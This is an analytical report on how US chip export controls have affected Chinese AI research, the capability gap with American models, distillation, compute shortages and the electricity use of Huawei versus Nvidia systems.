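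Jin and colleagues use a crude method to tell the two countries apart. They count every fork made up to a certain hour of the day as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" group also includes forks made during the European working day and the American morning.

The timing of the controls also causes problems. The researchers measure changes from the week before each event, but the week before the October 2022 controls was China's National Day holiday, when many programmers were not working. The comparison with other software should remove much of the holiday's effect, but it cannot remove the effect of a popular new model, and DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 controls.

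Their second measure is the number of AI papers about saving compute or memory, which they identify by keywords such as "quantization" and "low latency". After the 2022 controls, this number grew more in China than in the United States. But raw counts rise with total research output. Suppose both countries start with 100 efficiency papers out of 1,000 AI papers. If China then publishes 300 out of 3,000 and the United States 200 out of 2,000, the measure shows a Chinese lead of 100 papers, although efficiency papers are still 10 per cent of each country's total. The measure also counts a paper once for each author, so larger Chinese teams would raise the Chinese total.

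A study of this kind can show that Chinese activity changed at about the same time as the controls, but to show that the controls caused the change, it would have to rule out other events from that period. The most important was the release of ChatGPT, less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, which set off a worldwide rush into language models and made running them cheaply much more valuable. The sample of papers starts in 2022 and covers only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether Chinese research was already moving in this direction. Jin and colleagues therefore write that the controls are "associated with" these changes.

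A better test would compare the share of work on efficiency at Chinese research groups that lost access to chips with the share at groups that had stockpiled or rented enough. Even this would only show whether the shortage changed what groups worked on, because a group can publish more papers on saving memory while its methods as a whole improve more slowly.

### Which resources did developers learn to save?

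The controls first made fast links between chips scarce, then computing power and, from December 2024, high-bandwidth memory. If the controls were steering research, Chinese developers should have worked on using less of each in that order.

DeepSeek's record fits this only in part. Its engineers put a lot of work into coping with the H800's slow links, as the theory predicts. But their mixture-of-experts design put more traffic on those links to save arithmetic, which the H800 was not short of. The limited number of chips may explain this choice better than each chip's limits. DeepSeek introduced its compressed KV cache with V2 in May 2024, seven months before the memory controls, when Chinese companies could still freely buy the H20, which has very fast memory.

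Much of DeepSeek's work also involved adopting known methods rather than inventing new ones. Hicks noted that when something becomes expensive, producers can also turn to known methods that were not profitable before. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3, and even that share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. A shortage can make known methods spread faster in China without adding to the world's stock of methods.

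### Who gains when developers publish their methods?

DeepSeek describes its methods in detail, so American developers can use them too. CSIS argues that American developers may benefit more than DeepSeek because they can apply the methods to far more chips. Suppose an American developer has ten times as much compute as a Chinese developer, and the Chinese developer finds a method that doubles what either of them can get from their compute. If the Chinese developer keeps the method secret, the American lead falls to fivefold. Publishing it returns the lead to tenfold, or to more than tenfold if the method helps more at larger scale.

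American developers benefit least from the methods that were developed mainly because of the export controls. Techniques that compensate for the H800's slow links are of little use to a company that can buy chips with fast links. General improvements, such as a smaller cache, help everyone, but somebody would probably have found them without the controls.

Chinese developers also use American methods, as when Moonshot used an Nvidia technique in Kimi K3. But the leading American developers publish less about their best models than DeepSeek does. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between companies, which suggests that many useful methods do not spread quickly.

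Chinese developers could become more secretive too. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that they seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. But that summer, Moonshot released K3's parameters and a technical report on how it built the model.

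## Have the controls widened the gap between American and Chinese models?

In December 2026 the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best American models open to the public. In cybersecurity, the gap was four to seven months in British government tests in 2026. Neither gap is clearly larger than it was in early 2025. The controls have probably still made the gap wider than it would otherwise be, since Chinese developers now face delays that people close to them blame partly on a shortage of chips. The shortage seems to hurt these companies most when they try to serve many customers.

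### The gap since 2022

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. This works as a rough comparison of the two countries because the best open-weight model is now Chinese and the best closed ones are American. It works less well for 2023, when Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared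 in the 29 days since. Claude Fable 5.2 led that day with 368.

Open models were much further behind closed ones when the controls began to have an effect. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combines four tests, each scaled so that the best result of its time counts as 100. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, after two years of controls, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, nearly closing the gap to a leading American model.

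The evidence since then is mixed. By Raschka's method, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. On Epoch AI's index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, while an earlier Epoch AI figure was three months.

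*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

| What the test measures | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
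|---|---|---|
| General ability, K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | Raschka |
| General ability, K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity, British government tests | 4–7 months | AISI |

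### Why the measures differ

Sources disagree partly because they measured the gap at different times. On another Artificial Analysis index, the best open model was 12 points behind the best closed one before K3.1 Pro, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's October score as 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By early December, the gap was again 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Changes to the index's tests may explain part of this swing, but a single release on either side can change the gap substantially.

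The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Models can score higher on public questions because developers prepared for them or because the questions ended up in the training data, which probably explains why open models do worse on private ones. Cybersecurity may also become a poorer guide to general ability. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This can't explain the British result, which rests on other models, but later cybersecurity comparisons that include K3.1 Pro will partly reflect what Moonshot removed.

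Scores with a ceiling can also understate the gap between models. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any such measure, the gap between a well-funded developer and a poorer one eventually shrinks to nothing, even if the difference in their compute keeps growing. If one model gets 98 per cent of the answers right and another gets 99, they are only one point apart, but the second makes half as many mistakes. Under one standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. That difference matters little to someone who checks every answer, but a lot to someone who wants an AI agent to work alone for days.

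All these figures also leave out models that American developers have built but not released. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. If a private American model had reached K3.1 Pro's score three months before Fable 5.1 came out, the December lag would be six months instead of three. The public lag is the right figure for a customer choosing a product, but the private lag matters more to a government worried about cyberattacks or a developer using its best model to speed up its own research. Chinese developers have unreleased models as well, and counting those could shorten the lag.

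### How a shortage of compute becomes a delay

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose that the compute in leading training runs grows 4.1-fold a year and that better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, both of which are rough historical rates. Effective compute at the frontier then grows 4.1 × 3 = 12.3-fold a year. If a developer's effective compute is smaller by a factor D, it reaches today's frontier after

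lag in months = 12 × log(D) / log(12.3)

A developer with a tenfold deficit lags by 11 months. If it finds a method that triples its efficiency and keeps the method secret, its deficit falls to 3.3-fold and its lag to just under 6 months. Once it publishes the method and its competitors adopt it, the lag returns to 11 months.

This calculation assumes that a model's ability depends only on effective compute, that both sides' compute grows at the same rate, and that a new method helps equally at every scale. It also assumes that historical growth rates continue. If effective compute grew 25-fold a year, the same tenfold deficit would cause a lag of less than nine months. The lag can therefore shrink because the frontier is moving faster, even if China is not catching up.

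Under the formula, a three-month lag corresponds to only a 1.9-fold deficit in computing power. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, which would give a lag of about nine months. The observed gap is smaller partly because a country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to how much computing power goes into its best model. American companies spread their chips over several competing developers and many paying customers, while a Chinese developer can put a large share of its chips into one model. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad also count towards other countries' totals.

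### Talent, old chips and rented chips

Even Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, describes the talent at Chinese developers as world-class. In the United States, Amazon designs its own AI chips and faces no export controls, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December 2026, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag at release. Ergo may not be the best model Amazon could build, but its lag shows that having plenty of chips is not enough to put a developer's model near the frontier.

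Published methods also help by letting developers skip experiments that others have already run. The H800s and H20s that Chinese companies bought while it was still legal helped too. Those older chips meet a smaller share of developers' needs each year as training runs grow, and rented chips have made up much of the difference. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not import.

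Until November 2026, the rules let Chinese developers rent much of the computing power they could not buy, so the small gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence that chip controls do not work. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, was still surprised that the developers of closed models had not widened their lead, given how much more compute they had, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*.

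### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and traced the practice from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

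In one of these papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The same month, US authorities accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but distillation itself is not illegal and is common in other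 countries.

At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, 23 million exchanges come to 46 billion tokens, about 1/700 of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. Distillation on this scale therefore could not replace pre-training, but 23 million exchanges would be a very large amount for post-training, where the Shanghai researchers used about ten thousand examples. Anthropic's count does not show how many of the answers Moonshot used in training.

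A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason for the narrow gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, including engineering, algorithms and data. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to the US official. Moonshot has said K3's gains came mainly from its own new architecture.

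American developers have since made their models harder to distil, which gives a partial test of these claims. 佘 argues that Chinese models cannot depend entirely on distillation, because K3.1 Pro came out in October, after the new defences. This is a reasonable argument against complete dependence, but K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, and Moonshot could have used answers it collected before the defences were in place.

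Defences against distillation also appear to have slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because of these defences, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Constantin reports that they slowed Moonshot too, and that it began distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Distillation therefore seems to save Chinese developers a meaningful amount of time, though nobody has shown that it saves more than renting chips does.

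### Serving customers

A developer trains a model once but needs chips every time somebody uses it. A developer with a tenth as many chips as the leaders might match their models 11 months late, but it can still serve only about a tenth as many users with a model that takes the same computing power to run. Waiting doesn't solve this, because demand grows in the meantime.

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, soon after launching Kimi K3, because it did not have enough computing power, Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June, according to an official estimate that Tao cites, so demand is not the obstacle. Tao also quotes analysts who say that domestic chips can already handle many inference tasks, and that a long halt in H200 shipments would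 speed up the move to them.

Publishing a model's parameters is one way around the shortage, since companies abroad can then run the model on their own chips, but those companies, or the cloud services they use, keep most of the money. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes adoption as heavily concentrated in a few open models. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to gain ground mainly in repetitive automation, where a cheap model that is good enough beats an expensive one. Anthropic says that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones.

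Chinese models are often much cheaper than American ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open models in the British cyber tests cost far less to run than the closed ones. The discount has shrunk at the top of the market. Willison lists K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Scarce chips may be one reason for the smaller discount, though a model this large is expensive to run anywhere.

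The gap in revenue is far larger than the gap in ability. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. The controls explain only part of the revenue gap. InternetUA's *Обмеження США на чипи Nvidia збільшать відставання Китаю у сфері ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg Intelligence report that also cites a price war, low margins and a less developed market for paid business services, and forecasts that the Chinese industry will lose money until at least 2030. Low revenue can later cause a lag in ability, because it leaves less money for the next generation of chips and models.

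### What Chinese companies say, and the forecasts for 2027

Executives at leading Chinese developers have said they worry about falling further behind for lack of compute, according to Anthropic. It quotes an executive at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge" and dismissed the concern that imports would slow China's own chipmaking. Anthropic chose these quotations to support tighter controls, and executives who hope to buy chips have reasons to stress the shortage.

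Announcements of delays are harder to dismiss, since a listed company gains little from them. In November 2026 Tencent said that its next model would be late and that development would slow. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, links such delays to the chip controls.

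Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on chips it rents abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost access to them completely, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would push Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, although the company has started using its own data centre, which has Chinese chips.

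Slower releases widen the average gap even if each new model is no further behind at release than before. If a Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind American models when it comes out, the lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. If it releases a model every 12 months, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Smaller updates between releases, and releases by other Chinese developers, would reduce this effect.

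Most forecasts for 2027 are of a wider gap. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the new restrictions to widen a performance gap that it says had shrunk to a low of 3 per cent in September. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both put the gap at nine months, and Parekh says it was three to six months before. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, thinks the gap could last for quite some time but expects China to keep pace in making practical AI affordable.

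Anthropic makes the strongest claim, that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible by 2028 if the United States stops both the evasion of chip controls and distillation. At the growth rates used above, a 12-month lead requires 12 times as much effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires about 150 times as much. Rhodium Group's scenarios for computing power in 2030 would give a lead of 8 to 14 months under strict enforcement, or 5 to 8 months if Chinese companies could still rent computing power from American cloud providers. The upper end of Anthropic's range would therefore require something besides chips, such as an end to distillation or American models that greatly speed up American research.

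Such forecasts can be badly wrong in either direction. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the shrinking lag of open models to predict that one would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind.

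## How have the controls changed electricity demand and energy policy?

The controls have made AI computing in China use more electricity per operation, but they have barely changed national demand. In 2025 Huawei's leading system used 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same amount of computation. If all the Chinese-designed AI chips in use that year were this inefficient, they used about 8 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) more than Nvidia's would have, which is less than 0.1% of China's electricity consumption. The clearest policy response came from Chinese local governments, which cut power bills for data centres using domestic chips. American grids are under much more strain than China's, but mainly because the American AI boom has been so fast, not because of the controls.

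### Why older processes use more energy

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance in the transistor and its wires, which takes energy of roughly

E ≈ C × V²

where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage. Newer processes usually reduce both. If a new process cuts the capacitance by 20 per cent and the voltage by 10 per cent, each switch takes 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65 times as much energy as before.

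Denser chips also use less power because their wires are shorter. Long wires have more capacitance and need buffers, small circuits that refresh the signal and use power themselves. Huawei's plan to stack two layers of logic would shorten some of these wires, and Huawei reports that the first phone processor built this way uses 41 per cent less power. Epoch AI still expects the stacked chips of 2031 to be less energy-efficient than flat chips made on the 1.4-nanometre process whose density Huawei hopes to match.

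Nvidia's efficiency also comes from design choices. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia doubled the width of the units that multiply 8-bit and 4-bit numbers in its newest chip, Rubin, but left the 16-bit units unchanged. Rubin is therefore about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor with 8-bit numbers but only 1.6 times as fast with 16-bit numbers. Huawei could make the same choice, but wider units need more transistors, and SMIC can fit only half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

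Weaker chips also increase the power used by the network, because a system needs more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910C chips over 16 racks and connects them with optical links, which need a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) lists 6,912 transceivers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fits 72 chips into a single rack, close enough together to connect with copper cables instead.

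Chu and colleagues put the power of a conventional 800-gigabit transceiver at 16 to 17 watts. At that rate, Huawei's transceivers would draw about 114 kilowatts, a fifth of the system's power. The actual figure is probably lower because Huawei uses a simpler type. Even without transceivers, the system would use 1.8 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic, so most of the difference comes from the chips and servers.

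Optical links become a bigger problem as systems grow. Huawei's planned Atlas 960E will connect up to 4,096 chips. Connecting that many would take 48,000 ordinary optical modules, which would draw nearly 800 kilowatts at 16 watts each. Huawei will instead use 5,500 larger optical units placed close to the chips, according to notes on the Ascend line by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood.

### Huawei's systems and Nvidia's

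The usual comparison, from 2025, is between Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the full figures, which come from SemiAnalysis. Huawei's system does 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 559 kilowatts, while Nvidia's does 180,000 trillion and draws 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system therefore draws 1.87 watts for each trillion operations a second (TFLOP/s), 2.3 times Nvidia's 0.81. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5 in their text.

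The gap is smaller for memory. Huawei's system uses 1.8 times as much power per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, but only 1.1 times as much per terabyte of capacity. Huawei's disadvantage may therefore be closer to 1.8 times than 2.3 times when a model is generating answers.

Both companies now have successors. Huawei lists a power use of about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips, the building block of its Atlas 950 system. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 72 chips and draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, according to Chu and colleagues, and Nvidia publishes its speeds. Dividing power by speed gives:

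| System | Power (kW) | Watts per TFLOP/s, 16-bit | Watts per TFLOP/s, 8-bit | Watts per TB/s of memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 559 | 1.87 | No native 8-bit floating point | 455 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 145 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 252 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, one cabinet | about 100 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 391 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 180–220 | 0.63–0.76 | 0.14–0.17 | 129–157 |

On these figures, Huawei's disadvantage has grown to 4 to 5 times for 16-bit arithmetic and 10 to 12 times for 8-bit arithmetic. Its disadvantage in memory speed is 2.5 to 3 times.

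The newer figures are less exact than those for 2025. Huawei's figure leaves out the separate cabinets that connect the compute cabinets, so it understates the system's power use. But "about 100 kilowatts" may be the most the compute cabinet can draw, in which case it overstates the cabinet's usual power use. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin chips, which gives 0.63 watts per TFLOP/s for the whole site, so its rack figures do not seem to leave out much power use.

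Huawei's new system, which uses the 950DT chip, is less efficient at 16-bit arithmetic than its old one, which uses the 910C. Each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts in both systems, but the 950DT does 486 trillion operations a second, compared with 780 trillion for the 910C. TSMC made most of the 910C processors, while Huawei relies much more on SMIC for the 950 and uses smaller dies. Huawei lost TSMC as a direct result of American controls, and this seems to have reduced the efficiency of its chips as well as the number it can produce.

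Operations per watt are also an imperfect guide to useful work. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin rack handled 10 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor when the cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1, a much larger gain than the peak speeds suggest. Huawei has also started to promote "tokens per watt" as a measure (Constantin, 2026, *Tokens per watt*), but no independent test has used it to compare the two companies' latest systems.

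### What the inefficiency costs China

An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 100,000 H100-equivalents do 98.9 million TFLOP/s. Running them takes:

- on Nvidia's 2025 system, 98.9 million × 0.81 watts ≈ 80 megawatts
- on Huawei's 2025 system, 98.9 million × 1.87 watts ≈ 185 megawatts

The difference is 105 megawatts, or about 0.9 TWh over a year at full power. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity cost $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025, down from a national average of about $91 in 2022. At $56, the extra power costs about $51 million a year. The same computing power takes 330 CloudMatrix systems. Lockwood cites a price of $8.2 million each, which brings the total to about $2.7 billion. The extra electricity therefore costs about 2 per cent of the purchase price each year.

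China consumes more than 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, so even large numbers of inefficient chips make little difference to the national total:

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Extra electricity a year | Share of Chinese consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100,000 | 0.9 TWh | 0.01% |
| 1,000 CloudMatrix-type systems | 303,000 | 2.8 TWh | 0.03% |
| All Chinese-designed chips, end of 2025 | 904,000 | 8.3 TWh | 0.08% |
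| All AI chips in China, if they were all Huawei's | 2 million | 18 TWh | 0.2% |

The second row is close to what Huawei has installed. The company had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The last row is an upper limit, since more than half of the computing power in China comes from foreign chips.

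These totals are too high in one respect, because they are based on chips running at full power all year, and too low in another, because they exclude cooling. They are also based on the 2025 efficiency gap, and the newer chips could raise the total, but not by enough to matter nationally. If all 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 drew 1.5 kilowatts each around the clock, they would use about 20 TWh a year, or 0.2 per cent of China's electricity consumption.

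Estimates of Chinese data-centre demand differ by much more than this. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) includes several. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put demand at 100 TWh in 2024, while Chinese government figures suggested 150 to 200 TWh in 2025. Data centres have accounted for only 3 per cent of the growth in Chinese electricity demand since 2022, whereas demand from factories grew by 300 TWh in 2024 alone.

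The thresholds in the American rules also affected the efficiency of the chips that Nvidia sold to China. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, but the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. The 1.5 million H20s in China need about 600 megawatts, counting only the chips, while H100s with the same total arithmetic speed would need less than 160. But for work limited by memory speed, the H20 uses about half as much power as the H100. Chinese companies bought the H20 mainly for inference, which is often limited by memory speed, so much of the apparent waste may never have occurred.

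The controls may even have lowered China's electricity use overall, because they kept out chips that would have used power. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a case in which China bought three million H200s in 2026. Even at the efficiency of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, that much computing power would need about 2.4 gigawatts, or 21 TWh a year. That is more than twice the extra electricity used by all the Chinese-designed chips in the table. Beijing's own import limits also kept H200s out, so the US controls account for only part of that reduction.

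### Cheaper power for domestic chips

The inefficiency matters more to the companies that pay the electricity bills. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) cites a November 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese local governments were cutting energy bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that use domestic chips. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent faced higher electricity costs after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips that September. The subsidies therefore offset a cost that came partly from American controls and partly from Beijing restricting chips that Chinese companies could still buy.

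The discount roughly offsets the 2025 efficiency gap. A company that uses 2.3 times as much electricity at half the price pays 1.15 times as much for the electricity to do the same computation. Even at half price, electricity for a Huawei system would cost at least twice as much as for Nvidia's newest system doing the same computation, but no Chinese company can legally buy the Nvidia system.

At $56 per megawatt-hour, a CloudMatrix system running at full power uses about $274,000 of electricity a year. A subsidy that halves this bill saves $137,000 a year, less than 2 per cent of the system's price. For 1,000 systems, the subsidy would cost local governments about $137 million a year, a small sum for such an important industrial policy. The subsidy probably has less influence on what companies buy than the ban on foreign chips in new data centres that receive state money, which Reuters reported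 the same week.

### Moving data centres west

China launched its main policy on where to build data centres, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", in 2022, before that October's chip export controls. The policy aims to move computing that can tolerate delays to the west, where land is plentiful and wind and solar farms produce more electricity than local customers need. Data centres near the eastern cities would continue to handle work that needs an immediate response.

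Distributed solar projects in the west could sell power for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, a commentary published by an Australian think tank. The west's colder weather also reduces the cost of cooling. By 2024, 633 large data centres were running under the programme.

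Many of these data centres are underused. The Strategist reports utilisation as low as 20 to 30 per cent at some western sites, against a target of more than 60 per cent. Provinces competed to attract data centres with subsidies and tax breaks, and some built them without enough fibre-optic cable, skilled staff or local customers. Shaanxi, which was not chosen for the programme, built 22 large data centres in the hope of joining later. Beijing has since told cities not to add large data centres if utilisation at their existing ones is below 50 per cent.

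Data centres are probably sitting idle despite a shortage of chips because much of their spare capacity is unsuitable for large training runs. The Strategist describes sites with incompatible chip systems and too few skilled operators, which a developer could not easily combine for such a run. It also treats the power subsidies as further evidence of weak demand, but this seems doubtful because Huawei has more orders than it can fill and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for lack of computing power.

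Large training runs suit western China better than most inference does, because no user is waiting for an immediate answer. Huawei's large campus at Horinger is in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* also lists AI data centres in Guizhou and Anhui.

Efficient buildings can make up for some of the chips' inefficiency. The standard measure, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is a data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. China's average fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in the last year of a three-year plan announced in 2021, and the government then set a target of 1.25 for large data centres by 2025. Huawei says its liquid-cooled sites reach 1.1. Huawei's 2025 system in such a building would use 1.7 times as much electricity as Nvidia's system in an average Chinese data centre, instead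 of 2.3 times.

Building data centres in western China does not guarantee them clean power. Coal produces about 60 per cent of China's electricity, and Ye notes that high transmission costs and the variable output of wind and solar farms make it hard to trade green power between provinces. Western data centres can also add to water shortages, because many use water for cooling and much of the region is dry. Ningxia and Gansu have responded by requiring data centres to use water more efficiently.

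### Can cheap power replace good chips?

Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of power but too few chips. Since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has in total, so Chinese buyers can accept inefficient systems that American buyers might reject. Tom's Hardware agrees that customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best systems will hardly care about the power bill.

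The Strategist replies that generating electricity is different from having usable computing power. Its evidence on idle data centres supports this, but that evidence mostly concerns bad planning and does not show that power is scarce or that Huawei's best systems are idle.

Cheap electricity helps China run weak chips, but it does not help China make more of them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At the efficiency of Huawei's 2025 system, that much computing power would need about 43 gigawatts, or 373 TWh a year. In its electricity outlook, the IEA forecasts that Chinese demand will grow by 5.5 per cent, or more than 500 TWh, in 2026. In principle, China could therefore power enough Huawei systems to match Nvidia's entire annual output with less than one year's growth in electricity supply. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 4 per cent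 of that computing power.

DeepSeek, for example, reportedly plans to build a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At 100 kilowatts for every 64 chips, one gigawatt could run up to 640,000 of them, twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Those chips would have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. By Nvidia's figures, the same gigawatt could run 400,000 Rubin chips, with about 12 times as much computing power.

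Power can still be a constraint at a single site, even in a country with plenty of it. Delivering a gigawatt requires large transmission lines and substations. The IEA says the load from AI chips can repeatedly swing by more than half of a data centre's rated capacity within a second. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Huawei launched a data-centre design with battery storage that can help stabilise the grid.

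### World demand and the American grid

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's 2026 report on energy and AI. At that rate, Huawei's 2.3-fold energy disadvantage in 2025 equals just over four months of progress. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year.

Total demand is rising anyway, because people use AI more and for harder tasks. Video generation, long reasoning and work by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Some of this growth may be a rebound effect, in which cheaper computing leads people to use more of it.

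The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. That increase of about 70 TWh was roughly 8 per cent of the growth in world electricity demand. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand, and consumption at AI-focused sites to triple. The extra 8 TWh from China's inefficient chips is less than 2 per cent of what data centres used in 2025.

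In the United States, the IEA expects electricity demand to grow by close to 2 per cent in 2026, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry. That is slow by Chinese standards, but data centres are large and concentrated in particular places, and companies build them faster than utilities build transmission lines and power stations. Before a new site can draw power, the grid operator has to check whether the network can serve it, and the site often has to wait for upgrades. Developers also tend to ask for larger connections than they initially need, which makes it harder to plan for real demand.

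Many American developers have responded by planning their own gas-fired power stations. Satellite images show that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. A data centre that runs on its own generators needs spare ones for breakdowns and sudden changes in load, and the IEA estimates that it must build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses.

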